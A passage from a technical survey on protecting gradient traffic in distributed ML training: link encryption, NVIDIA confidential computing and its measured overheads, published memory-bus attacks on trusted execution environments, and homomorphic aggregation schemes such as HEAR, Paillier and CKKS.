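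The switch-based encryption system from Bångsbo and colleagues is far from viable for training, though they call it viable for production. The switch has no encryption hardware, so each packet loops through it ten times for every 16 bytes of payload. A 4,096-byte payload would need 2,560 passes. At 256 bytes the switch lost 18% of packets even under a very light load, and at 384 bytes the program would not compile. Traffic between each server and the switch also stays unencrypted.

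Both experiments used AES in ECB mode, which has no authentication tag and encrypts each 16-byte block separately. Identical blocks therefore produce identical ciphertexts. Gradients can contain many identical blocks. In a language model with a separate input embedding table, the table's gradient is zero in every row for a token absent from the batch. An eavesdropper who knew the layout could pick out the non-zero rows and list the tokens in the batch without breaking the cipher.

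A card running AES-GCM would also have to compute tags, so the full-speed result is encouraging but doesn't establish the overhead of authenticated encryption. Heer and colleagues report, from their own early tests and other published work, that the encryption hardware on NVIDIA's BlueField cards is too slow to use the cards' full bandwidth. Inavolu and Hasan claim full line rate for MACsec on a different card, but their slides include no measurements. Their design also runs the RDMA protocol in software on the card before the packets reach the encryption hardware, and that software could be slower than the encryption.

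### Encryption between sites

Ultra Ethernet 1.0 is designed for links of 10 to 150 metres, so traffic between sites needs another encryption method. MACsec suits these longer links because a company has far fewer long-distance fibres than cables in a data hall, and each fibre ends in a guarded building.

The three largest cloud providers all say they encrypt traffic between sites. Azure says it applies MACsec by default to customer traffic between data centres. AWS says it encrypts traffic between its regions at the physical layer before the traffic leaves its facilities, and Google says it encrypts data that leaves the physical boundaries it controls. Link encryption protects all traffic, including RDMA packets, only between the two ends of the link, so it does not protect traffic inside the cluster.

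Providers also offer some encryption inside a region. AWS's network hardware automatically encrypts traffic between many types of rented machine, and Azure offers encryption for virtual networks. Neither feature necessarily covers RDMA traffic, because GPU machines often send it through separate cards and a separate network, as Azure's InfiniBand machines do. A tenant should ask the provider to confirm in writing whether the RDMA network is encrypted.

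In all these cases the provider holds the keys, so the encryption does not protect a single owner from the cloud operator. An owner who wants to hold the keys can add a second layer of encryption, which takes little processing power when exchanges are infrequent. Google's four-region training run needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between sites, and the processor in Heer and colleagues' test encrypted several times that rate without special hardware. The keys would still be in the memory of rented machines, where an operator might read them unless confidential computing prevents it.

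### Failures that leave traffic exposed or stop a run

The worst failure is sending traffic unencrypted without noticing, which can happen because training works perfectly well on plaintext. If someone configures a key but the TLS library is missing, NCCL returns an error instead of continuing unencrypted. But an encryption rule can still miss some traffic. NVIDIA's *East-west Overlay Encryption*, an older guide to IPsec on BlueField-2 cards, has a configuration that encrypts only packets addressed to UDP port 4789, which carries a type of network tunnel called VXLAN. RoCEv2 uses port 4791, so RDMA packets sent outside the tunnel would not match the rule and would leave unencrypted.

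The same guide describes a setting, "auto", that uses encryption hardware if it is available. If it isn't, the card's general-purpose processors do the encryption, which slows the run but does not expose data. The setting "full" stops with an error instead, which is safer for a large job because somebody will notice that the hardware is unavailable.

An engineer can test for plaintext by filling the gradient buffers with one repeated value, running an all-reduce, and capturing the packets at a switch. If the value appears in the capture, encryption is off. If the same 16 unreadable bytes repeat throughout the capture, the system is probably using ECB mode. The test should cover every kind of link in the job, since different rules may apply to each.

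Inavolu and Hasan offer a way to prevent the problem in clusters that run Kubernetes, software that assigns jobs to machines. Each machine reports whether its network card supports both RDMA and MACsec, and a job can require both. The scheduler then places the job only on machines that support them. If none is available, the job waits instead of starting and exposing its traffic without warning.

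Changing keys can also interrupt training. NCCL's processes must keep the same secret until the job ends. NVIDIA warns that changing it while connections are active may prevent processes with different secrets from reconnecting. Suppose a security team replaces every secret in the cluster each week, and one worker crashes and restarts with the new secret. The others will refuse its connection, and the whole run will stall because an all-reduce needs every worker. This looks like an ordinary network fault unless the logs record the failed handshake. The team can avoid the problem by changing secrets only when the job restarts from a checkpoint.

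In the BlueField-2 configuration, the card ignores any setting that schedules key changes by time and accepts only a limit on the number of packets. If an engineer schedules a new key every hour, the card doesn't generate new keys on that schedule or report an error.

Encryption can also break a run by making packets longer. NVIDIA's guide adds 26 bytes to the permitted packet size for IPsec and 50 for the VXLAN tunnel. Without that allowance, the network may deliver short test messages but drop full-sized gradient packets, so the job starts normally and then hangs at its first large all-reduce.

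### What packet sizes and timing reveal

An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt anything can still count bytes. Someone who knows that eight GPUs share a ring and counts 448 MB from each per step, after allowing for headers, can run the ring formula backwards to find the gradient's size:

*M* = 448 × 8/14 = 256 MB.

At two bytes per value, that is a model with 128 million parameters. Pipeline traffic can reveal the number of tokens in a transfer. Avesani and colleagues calculate the size of an activation transfer as *B* × *T* × *d* × *s*, where *B* is the number of sequences, *T* their length in tokens, *d* the hidden dimension and *s* the bytes per value. If *d* is 768 and *s* is 2, a 50 MB transfer holds activations for about 33,000 tokens.

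The timing of the traffic also reveals the pace of the run. The interval between regular bursts shows how long a step takes, and a long silence suggests a failure or a pause to save a checkpoint. In a DiLoCo run, the gap between exchanges shows how long each site trains alone.

Avesani and colleagues use their formulas to predict traffic from a known design, which is easier than inferring the design from traffic. On a real cluster, several jobs may share a link, and software may overlap one exchange with the next. The arithmetic shows that encrypted traffic contains this information, but not how reliably an outsider could extract it.

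The sizes of encrypted messages should reveal little about the training text in an ordinary model, because the gradient has the same length whatever the batch contains. Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception. They send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, so the amount of traffic to each part can depend on the text.

MACsec leaves these patterns visible because it encrypts packets but not the gaps between them. *Chaotic Encryption for 10-Gb Ethernet Optical Links* (2024) proposes encrypting the continuous stream of bits on the fibre instead, so that an eavesdropper on the fibre can't tell a burst of gradients from an idle line. The link loses no throughput. These benefits come from where the encryption happens, not from the paper's unconventional cipher. The equipment at each end still handles individual packets, so to hide the pattern from a switch, the owner would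 have to send dummy traffic between bursts, using bandwidth that other jobs might need.

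## Encrypting traffic between GPUs with confidential computing

Confidential computing runs a job inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas meant to prevent the machines' operator from reading or changing their contents, including keys and gradients. On NVIDIA hardware, one such environment covers a virtual machine on the server's CPU and another covers each GPU, and the traffic between them is encrypted.

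### Starting a confidential job

NVIDIA documents the process only in outline. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it on an H100, a Hopper-generation NVIDIA GPU, by modifying the published parts of NVIDIA's driver and intercepting calls to the closed parts.

The job runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key the host's software cannot access. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. At launch, the CPU records a cryptographic hash of the software it loads so a remote party can later check what is running.

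An administrator then switches the GPU to confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU next resets. The GPU checks the signature on each piece of firmware before running it, and blocks the host from accessing most of the GPU's memory and control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this block by reading the H100's whole register space from the host, about 4.2 million addresses. In normal mode, 7.94% of the addresses (about 333,000) returned a non-zero value, compared with 1,042 addresses in confidential mode. NVIDIA doesn't publish a full description of its registers, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those 1,042 reveal something useful.

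Next, the driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. 32 of the keys protect bulk copies of data, and the other 12 protect commands and other control traffic. Each data channel also counts its messages, so the receiver rejects any message that an attacker records and sends again.

Attestation follows. Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique secret key fused into the chip and a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA. When the GPU starts, it combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its attestation reports. A verifier program in the virtual machine then carries out these checks:

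1. It collects the chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that a tampered driver can't supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate has lost its validity.
3. It requests a signed report from the GPU, with 64 records that contain hashes of firmware and settings.
4. It compares those hashes with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver. Any mismatch fails the check.

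If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work. The CPU issues a similar signed statement about the virtual machine. NVIDIA runs a service that checks both statements together. The owner can then send the machine secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model.

A successful check shows the owner that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running firmware NVIDIA recognises, in the expected configuration. The firmware may still have bugs, and the owner has to trust NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

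### What the host can still see

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so data crosses PCIe through a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both sides can access. The sender encrypts the data before writing it to the buffer, and the receiver copies the ciphertext into its own protected memory and decrypts it.

Gu and colleagues found gaps in this protection. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves the headers readable, so an attacker on the host can follow the progress of each command. The attacker can also change the markers that show which command comes next, which could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The time a transfer takes also reveals something about its size. None of these gaps exposes a gradient, but they could only infer how the system protects users' own data, because that part of NVIDIA's software is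 closed. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA.

### NVLink protection by generation

Inside a server, gradients travel between GPUs mostly over NVLink, and its protection depends on the generation of hardware.

| Generation | Largest protected group | PCIe traffic | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 GPU | Encrypted | Not used |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Encrypted | Plaintext |
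| Blackwell, HGX servers | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted in hardware |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |

On Hopper, multi-GPU jobs must use Protected PCIe mode. NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode to improve performance, although attestation does cover the switches. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose data on the NVLink connections, but adds that equipment for decoding a proprietary link may be hard to obtain. That difficulty would hinder a lone intruder, but would protect less against a cloud operator with money and unlimited access to the machines.

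Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware on the NVLink connection, which runs at or near full link speed according to a reply in another thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Software support came later. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed the B200, a Blackwell GPU, for single-GPU confidential mode only (NVIDIA, 2025). A user in the thread later reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590. An auditor should therefore check the GPU model, the driver version and the active mode.

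NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell racks appear to lack this protection. Confidential mode on the GPU requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, and these racks use NVIDIA's Grace CPU, for which NVIDIA lists confidential computing as "NA".

NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has a single trusted execution environment spanning the whole rack, with encryption on PCIe and on the links between GPUs, between CPUs, and between CPUs and GPUs. It says the rack is in full production and promises "near-native performance", but its description of the security design includes no measurements. The listed encryption covers only links within the rack, so a job on more than 72 GPUs needs separate encryption for the traffic it sends between racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet.

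### An emulated cost: 8.68 times slower

The two main studies of the overhead that confidential computing adds to training reach very different results. Lee and colleagues studied data-parallel training before NVIDIA released drivers that supported it in confidential mode. They implemented AES-GCM as ordinary GPU code and ran it whenever part of a gradient entered or left a GPU.

With *n* GPUs, a ring all-reduce takes 2(*n* − 1) exchanges. In each one, a GPU encrypts the chunk it sends and decrypts the chunk it receives, so one all-reduce costs each GPU

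2 × 2(*n* − 1) = 4(*n* − 1) operations.

Training software usually splits the gradient into several all-reduces. PyTorch, the library Lee and colleagues used, collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce as soon as a bucket fills, while the GPU is still calculating the rest. With *k* buckets, each GPU performs 4*k*(*n* − 1) operations per training step. GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fills 142 buckets, so on four GPUs the count is

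4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704.

ResNet-50, a much smaller image classifier, fills five buckets and needs only 60 operations.

On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average with encryption as without it. The ratio was 3.29 for ResNet-50 and 41.6 for GPT-2-XL. On eight GPUs, the average ratio rose to 16, and the ratio for GPT-2-XL rose to 81.8.

Larger buckets greatly reduced the slowdown. When Lee and colleagues raised PyTorch's bucket setting to 400 MB, GPT-2-XL needed 9 all-reduces per step instead of about 145. Each took 1.6 times as long to protect, but the whole step took 3.03 times as long as the unencrypted one. The count of nine looks too low, since nine all-reduces of the reported 430 MB would carry 3.9 GB of a roughly 6 GB gradient, but this doesn't affect the measured times. At 800 MB the overhead rose again. Larger buckets also leave less communication to overlap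 with computation, which is why PyTorch's default is small.

Sharded training suffered much less. On two GPUs, encryption slowed it by 21%, while data-parallel training with the best bucket size slowed by 62%.

### A measured cost: 10 to 24%

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used real NVLink encryption on eight B200s in a single server. They ran each job with and without confidential mode on the same machine, changing nothing else. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead.

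| Model and number format | Step without protection | Step with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, bf16 (16 bits) | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, FP8 (8 bits) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid put the usual performance loss at 10 to 13% and recommend bf16. The reason for the larger 24% loss with FP8 remains unclear. They attribute it to communication taking up more of a shorter step, but their FP8 step was slightly longer than the bf16 step even without encryption.

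They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs, but other costs may have contributed. In a separate test on four GPUs, encryption cut all-reduce bandwidth from 185 to 156 GB per second. They list this as a 10% loss, but it is 16%, which makes each all-reduce take about 19% longer. For that alone to slow the bf16 job by 13%, communication would have had to take up about 70% of the unencrypted step. Another possible cause is the delay in sending each piece of work to the GPU, which rose by about 12 microseconds on one GPU and 31 on eight.

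NVIDIA reports throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5% on eight-GPU B300 servers, but only for running a trained model. Training exchanges much more data between GPUs, so those figures are weak evidence of how much it would slow down.

### Why the results differ

Most of the gap arises because Lee and colleagues ran the encryption on the GPU's general-purpose processors, which also had to do the training, while Blackwell has separate hardware for encryption. They checked their code against a real H100 in confidential mode, and their times for BERT and GPT-2 differed from the real ones by 1.3% on average. But that check used a single GPU, so it tested the connection between CPU and GPU, not the emulated NVLink encryption.

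The slowdown depends heavily on the hardware. By a rough calculation, GPT-2-XL should slow down by less than 10% on Blackwell, even with small buckets. With 142 buckets and four GPUs, each GPU sends 852 chunks per step. Asad and Grunseid measured 14.5 microseconds for a short encrypted write between two GPUs and 3.7 microseconds without encryption. If every send took the extra 10.8 microseconds, the total would be about 9 milliseconds per step, and the lower bandwidth would add perhaps as much again. The unencrypted steps in Lee and colleagues' two-GPU tests took between 200 and 800 milliseconds. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from different machines.

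The workloads differed too. GPT-2-XL filled so much of the GPU's memory that Lee and colleagues could process only one example per GPU at a time, which left little calculation to hide the time spent on encryption. Asad and Grunseid trained far larger models with tensor and expert parallelism, which exchange activations throughout the step. Neither study measured data-parallel gradient exchange over hardware-encrypted NVLink. The overhead there will probably be lower than the 10 to 13% that Asad and Grunseid found, because much of the exchange can overlap with calculation.

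Asad and Grunseid's figures are the better guide for a single owner choosing hardware today. The emulation is still a useful warning for anyone who plans to encrypt gradients in software, and large buckets make sense in either case. The owner should also time the actual job in both modes, restarting the machine between runs. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss on a job whose true loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state.

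### Features that confidential mode switches off

NVSwitch, the chip that connects the GPUs in a server, can normally deliver one message to several GPUs at once. Confidential mode blocks this multicast feature, probably because each pair of GPUs needs its own keys, while multicast sends the same data to every recipient. Software that relies on multicast has to use another method.

Confidential mode also disables detailed profiling and precise GPU timers, because both could leak information. Losing precise timers can slow a job indirectly, because some libraries time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest. With unreliable timers, they may keep a slow one. Engineers can switch those libraries to a different clock on the GPU, as Asad and Grunseid did. Without the usual profiling tools, they will still find it harder to discover why a confidential job is slow.

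The most serious loss for large training runs is GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read gradients straight from GPU memory.

### Traffic between servers

Without GPUDirect RDMA, a gradient passes through the CPU at both ends instead of being transferred directly, which requires three encryptions and three decryptions. The sending GPU encrypts the gradient and places it in the staging buffer. The sending virtual machine decrypts it, encrypts it again for the network and passes it to the network card. The receiving virtual machine decrypts it and encrypts it again for its own GPU, which decrypts it.

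The virtual machine has to encrypt data before it reaches the network card, even if the card has its own MACsec or IPsec hardware, because the card is outside the trusted boundary and reads from memory that the host can also read. TLS over ordinary sockets, which NCCL supports, fits this arrangement better than RDMA does.

Asad and Grunseid measured the first part of the route, the encrypted path between a GPU and the CPU. It reached about 10 GB per second, because only about one CPU core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. Adding threads did not help, and with 16 threads the speed towards the GPU fell to 5.4 GB per second. In the earlier eight-GPU example, each GPU sends 448 MB per step. If those GPUs were in separate servers, moving that data to the CPU would take about 45 milliseconds, while an 800-gigabit network link could carry it in 4.5 milliseconds. Neither study measured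 a complete exchange between servers, but Lee and colleagues expect the CPU's encryption to be the main bottleneck.

The detour through the CPU matters much less between regions, because 10 GB per second (80 gigabits per second) is far more than Google's four-region run needed. A single owner could therefore run DiLoCo between confidential servers in different regions without the detour slowing it much, although it would slow a large cluster that exchanges gradients at every step.

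The planned remedy is trusted I/O, which lets a virtual machine check a device by attestation and then give it direct access to private memory over an encrypted PCIe link. With both the GPU and the network card inside the trusted boundary, GPUDirect RDMA could work again. The CPU, both devices and the operating system must support trusted I/O. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers with the 590 driver. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system. NVIDIA lists the relevant standards for Vera Rubin. Even with trusted I/O, the network card would still have to encrypt the traffic before sending it across the network.

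### Attacks on the CPU's memory

A GPU's main memory is inside the chip package, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who cut the package open to probe it. The CPU's memory usually sits on removable modules, which are much easier to reach. An attacker who breaks into the CPU's memory also defeats the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds the session keys and handles the data before the GPU receives it.

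Lee and colleagues describe memory encryption as a safeguard against probing the memory bus and replaying old data, but attacks published since then show that it is a weak one. Current Intel and AMD server processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone watching the bus can recognise repeated values, as an eavesdropper can with ECB mode on a network.

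*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) used about $10 of equipment to reprogram a small chip on a memory module so that the module reported twice its real size. Two addresses then led to the same memory, which let the attacker bypass the access controls of AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD responded with firmware that checks the modules at start-up. *Battering RAM*, by an overlapping group in the same year, got past such checks with a $50 circuit board placed between the module and its socket. The board behaved normally during start-up, then began redirecting addresses. The attack worked on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory.

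*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended these attacks to DDR5, the memory in current servers. With less than $1,000 of equipment, the researchers recorded traffic on the memory bus and used the repeated ciphertexts to work out secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that a virtual machine is running under TDX. The researchers also used extracted keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing, so that an unprotected job could appear protected. An owner who relied on attestation would then send the model and its keys to a machine the attacker could read.

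The attacker has to open a server and install the device, and TEE.fail also requires administrator control of the host's software. An outside hacker rarely has both kinds of access, but a cloud operator does, and some of its technicians may too. An attacker who uses this access once to steal an attestation key can then forge attestation statements elsewhere until the manufacturer revokes the key.

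Intel and AMD replied that their memory encryption is not meant to protect against attacks with such devices, and AMD said it had no plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail. This leaves a gap for customers, because cloud providers often present confidential computing as protection from the provider itself.

Researchers have also found flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP that can be exploited without physical access. Manufacturers can usually fix these with firmware updates, and an owner can refuse to send keys to a machine whose attestation shows old firmware. Physical attacks require other measures, such as guarded data centres and contracts that let the owner inspect them. The owner can also accept attestations only from specific processors that the provider has registered as being in those buildings, so that a key stolen from a server elsewhere would be useless to the attacker.

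## Adding up gradients while they stay encrypted

An aggregator needs only the sum of the gradients it receives, but with AES-GCM it has to decrypt each one before adding it. Homomorphic encryption lets a machine without the key add the ciphertexts, and the result decrypts to the sum. The overhead depends mainly on whether the senders trust one another. Workers that belong to one owner can share secret keys and use a fast scheme, while hospitals that don't trust the aggregator usually use public-key schemes, which have far higher overhead.

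### Switches that add up gradients

Some network switches can add gradients themselves. Each worker sends its gradient to the switch once and gets the total back, so each of the eight GPUs in the earlier example would send 256 MB per step instead of the ring's 448 MB. SHARP, a proprietary scheme from Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA), does this in certain InfiniBand switches with built-in floating-point units. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (Sapio, Canini and colleagues, 2019) describes SwitchML, which does it on programmable Ethernet switches that can add only integers.

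SwitchML's workers therefore multiply their gradient values by a scaling factor and round them. With a factor of 100, the values 1.56 and 4.23 become 156 and 423. The switch adds them to get 579, and the workers divide by 100 to recover 5.79. A factor of 10 would give 16 + 42 = 58, or 5.8, which is off by 0.01. A switch has only a few tens of megabytes of memory, too little for a whole gradient, so the workers send their gradients in pieces. Each packet carries at most 256 values because the switch can process only a limited number of bytes per packet at full speed. Once every worker has sent its packet for a given piece, the switch returns the total to all of them and reuses the memory. With 16 workers, SwitchML trained four network-limited models 1.13 to 2.27 times as fast as NCCL over RDMA.

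The switch processes every gradient in plaintext. Sapio and colleagues suggest that, given the speed gain, "one might simply forego encryption for ML training traffic". They expect hardware that decrypts and re-encrypts inside the switch to be costly, and they leave homomorphic encryption to future work. Going without encryption is defensible for a company that runs its own switches in its own building. On a rented cluster, it would expose every gradient to the cloud operator, and confidential computing would not prevent this because the switch is outside the trusted execution environments.

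### HEAR: noise that the workers can remove

*HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) describes an encryption scheme for this case. Each worker adds pseudorandom noise to every value before sending it, and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed number, so totals wrap around. For 32-bit integers that number is 2³², where ordinary computer addition already wraps, so the switch needs no changes.

The example below uses 100 instead, so only the last two digits count. Three workers hold the values 5, 12 and 7, which add up to 24.

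| | Worker 0 | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Switch's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient value | 5 | 12 | 7 | |
| Worker's own noise | 83 | 41 | 60 | |
| Sent in the simple version | 5 + 83 = 88 | 12 + 41 = 53 | 7 + 60 = 67 | 208, or 8 |
| Sent in HEAR | 5 + 83 − 41 = 47 | 12 + 41 − 60 = −7, or 93 | 7 + 60 = 67 | 207, or 7 |

In the simple version, each worker adds up all the noise to get 184, which is 84 modulo 100. It subtracts this from the switch's total, and 8 − 84 = −76, which is 24 modulo 100. A ciphertext reveals nothing to the switch about the gradient value, because the noise is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. But every worker has to generate all the other workers' noise to remove it. With 1,000 workers, each one generates 1,000 pseudorandom numbers per gradient value.

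HEAR avoids this by making most of the noise cancel. Every worker except the last also subtracts the next worker's noise, so 41 and 60 are each added once and subtracted once. Only worker 0's noise is left, and subtracting it gives 7 − 83 = −76, which is again 24 modulo 100. A worker generates at most two pseudorandom numbers to encrypt a value and one to decrypt the total, however many workers take part. Encryption doesn't make a value longer, and the noise changes with every all-reduce, so a repeated value looks different each time.

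On Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer, HEAR reached about 80% of the throughput of an unencrypted all-reduce, with 16 MiB messages of integers and up to 1,152 processes. In simulated training with floating-point gradients, an iteration took 31% longer for the image classifier ResNet-152 and 3 to 17.5% longer for three other models, including GPT-3. The throughput tests ran on CPUs, and the published set-up includes no switch that performs the addition. They measure how much encryption reduces throughput, but not how much of the speed gain from in-network addition would remain.

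Combining HEAR with SwitchML would also take some redesign. SwitchML's workers choose their scaling factor by each sending the size of their largest gradient value to the switch, which picks the maximum. HEAR rules out such comparisons on encrypted values, because an attacker could submit known values and use the comparisons to work out a secret one. The workers would have to agree on the factor some other way, or let the switch see roughly how large the gradients are.

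### Where HEAR stops protecting

HEAR's workers have to trust one another. Every worker holds worker 0's key, so worker 1, which also has its own, can decrypt whatever worker 0 sends:

47 − 83 + 41 = 5.

This does no harm when one company owns both machines, but it makes HEAR unsuitable for hospitals that want to hide their updates from each other. Even a single owner would lose some secrecy if an intruder took over one worker and could also watch the network.

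The protection is weaker for floating-point numbers. HEAR multiplies them by noise instead of adding it, and all the workers must use the same noise so that their results can be summed. An eavesdropper who divides one worker's ciphertext by another's therefore gets roughly the ratio of their gradient values. The switch also needs modified floating-point arithmetic, and the workers must either send two extra bits per value or lose precision, by just under a factor of ten in the worst case. Converting gradients to integers first, as SwitchML does, avoids all these problems.

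HEAR does not detect tampering either. If a hostile switch adds 10 to a ciphertext, the decrypted sum is 10 too high and the workers cannot tell. Chrapek and colleagues describe authentication tags that a switch could add up along with the ciphertexts, but estimate that these might increase traffic by more than 200%. They know of no such tags for floating-point numbers.

### Paillier: an aggregator without a key

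When several organisations train together, they can use a public-key scheme. Anyone with the public key can encrypt, but only the private key decrypts. Paillier, a scheme from 1999, has been a popular choice for federated learning. Its public key is a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a value *m*, the sender picks a random number *r* and computes

E(*m*) = (1 + *n*)ᵐ × *r*ⁿ mod *n*².

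Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents of (1 + *n*), so

E(*x*) × E(*y*) mod *n*² = E(*x* + *y*).

With *n* = 15, for example, the value 3 encrypts to 53 (using *r* = 2) and the value 4 to 223 (using *r* = 7). The aggregator multiplies the two ciphertexts modulo 225 and gets 119, which the holder of the private key decrypts to 7. The aggregator learns neither the two values nor their sum.

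The drawback is that encryption makes gradients much larger. A secure key has an *n* of at least 2,048 bits, and a ciphertext is a number modulo *n*², so even with the smallest secure key it takes 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes. A 2-byte gradient value therefore grows 256-fold, and the 256 MB gradient from the earlier example becomes 65.5 GB. *BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports growth of only 64 times for 4-byte values because it counts a ciphertext as no longer than the key. Its benchmark works out at about 614 bytes per value, including extra data such as the value's exponent.

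Paillier is also slow. In that benchmark, encrypting 900,000 values took 1,153 seconds. At the same rate, encrypting one update for a model of 128 million parameters would take about 46 hours.

### Packing many values into one ciphertext

A Paillier ciphertext can hold about 2,048 bits of data, and a gradient value fills only a small part of that. BatchCrypt rounds each value to 16 bits and packs 100 of them into one long integer before encrypting. This reduces the encrypted size to about 5 bytes per value.

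Packing works only if the sums don't overflow into each other. Suppose one participant has the values 12 and 30 and another has 25 and 81. The correct sums are 37 and 111. If they pack the values as 1230 and 2581, the total is 3811, which reads as 38 and 11 because the second sum has overflowed into the first. With a spare digit for each value, they send 012030 and 025081, and the total, 037111, reads correctly. BatchCrypt leaves spare bits for the same reason. It also caps unusually large gradient values and shrinks the rest according to the number of participants, so that the total always fits.

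Zhang and colleagues tested this with nine participants in five data centres on three continents. Packing made each training iteration 23 to 93 times faster than unpacked Paillier and cut traffic by a factor of 66 to 101. For their largest model, a text generator with 4.02 million weights, an iteration took 95 seconds with packing, 8,777 seconds without it, and 12.8 seconds without encryption. They estimated that training this model to completion on Amazon's cloud would cost about $930 with packing and $75,000 without.

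Rounding to 16 bits did little or no harm to accuracy. With 8 bits, an image classifier fell from 74.0 to 71.5%.

### Lattice schemes and billion-parameter models

Newer homomorphic schemes rest on the difficulty of solving systems of linear equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers call them lattice schemes. A ciphertext is a pair (*c*₀, *c*₁) of long lists of numbers, and the private key *s* satisfies

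*c*₀ + *c*₁*s* = *m* + a small error,

where *m* is a scaled-up version of the message. Adding two pairs adds their messages, and also their errors, which stay small enough to ignore. CKKS, the lattice scheme most suited to gradients, works directly on decimal numbers and treats the error as a slight loss of precision.

*FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used CKKS with 4,096 values in each ciphertext and measured the overhead of combining fully encrypted models from three participants.

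| Model | Parameters | Size unencrypted | Size encrypted | Time unencrypted | Time encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 98 MB | 1.58 GB | 5.4 s | 47 s |
| BERT | 109 million | 418 MB | 6.78 GB | 20 s | 137 s |
| Llama 2 | 6.74 billion | 13.5 GB | 417 GB | 40 min | 3.6 h |

These ciphertexts take about 65 bytes per value, far more than BatchCrypt's 5, but CKKS is much faster. The whole step for BERT took 1.3 microseconds per parameter, while a BatchCrypt participant needed about 13 microseconds per parameter just to encrypt. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different machines.

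The Llama 2 result shows that CKKS can handle a model with billions of parameters, but it covers only the combining step, not a training run. Sending the model is also an obstacle. Each participant would need more than seven hours to upload 417 GB at 15.6 MB per second, the speed Jin and colleagues used for traffic between AWS regions in the United States and northern Europe.

One proposal saves time by encrypting only the parameters that reveal most about the training data. Encrypting only 10% of the parameters shrank the upload for an image model from 5.35 GB to 844 MB. In the reported tests, this stopped a 2019 inversion attack on images, and encrypting 30% stopped a 2022 attack on text. DAGER, one of the attacks described earlier, gives reason for caution because it needs the gradients of only two attention layers. The server also receives the remaining 70 to 90% of the model in plaintext,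 which matters to anyone who wants to keep the weights secret.

Sending fewer parameters and encrypting all of them is safer than encrypting only some. When Jin and colleagues sent only LoRA's add-on matrices, the encrypted update for BERT shrank from 6.78 GB to 16.7 MB, compared with 418 MB for the full model without encryption. A group of hospitals fine-tuning a public model could easily send 16.7 MB updates. Pre-training changes every parameter, so LoRA can't shrink its updates.

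Pairwise masks, the basis of most secure aggregation, need much less computation than Paillier or CKKS, but they reveal the sum to the aggregator.

### Who holds the private key

These systems fail mainly through poor custody of the private key. If the aggregator has the key, it can decrypt each update as it arrives, and homomorphic encryption no longer hides the updates from the aggregator. The system would still train correctly, so nobody would notice the problem from the results.

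BatchCrypt and the standard version of FedML-HE give every participant a copy of the same private key and keep it from the aggregator. In BatchCrypt, one randomly chosen participant generates the key pair and sends it to the others. Withholding the key stops a curious aggregator that acts alone. But if one participant passes the key to the aggregator, or an intruder steals it, the aggregator can read everyone's updates. A cloud operator that hosts both the aggregator and one hospital's training machines might obtain the ciphertexts from the aggregator and the key from the training machines, even if no one colluded. Confidential computing on the hospital's machines would make this harder.

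FedML-HE can also use a separate server, called a key authority, to generate and distribute the keys. Jin and colleagues assume that this server never cooperates with the aggregator, which is hard to believe if the same company runs both.

An auditor should therefore list every machine and person with access to the private key, and then everything and everyone with access to individual ciphertexts. Any machine or person on both lists can read the updates. The auditor should also check the software. BatchCrypt's printed algorithm swaps the keys, so participants encrypt with the private key and decrypt with the public one, though the accompanying text is correct.

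### Splitting the key

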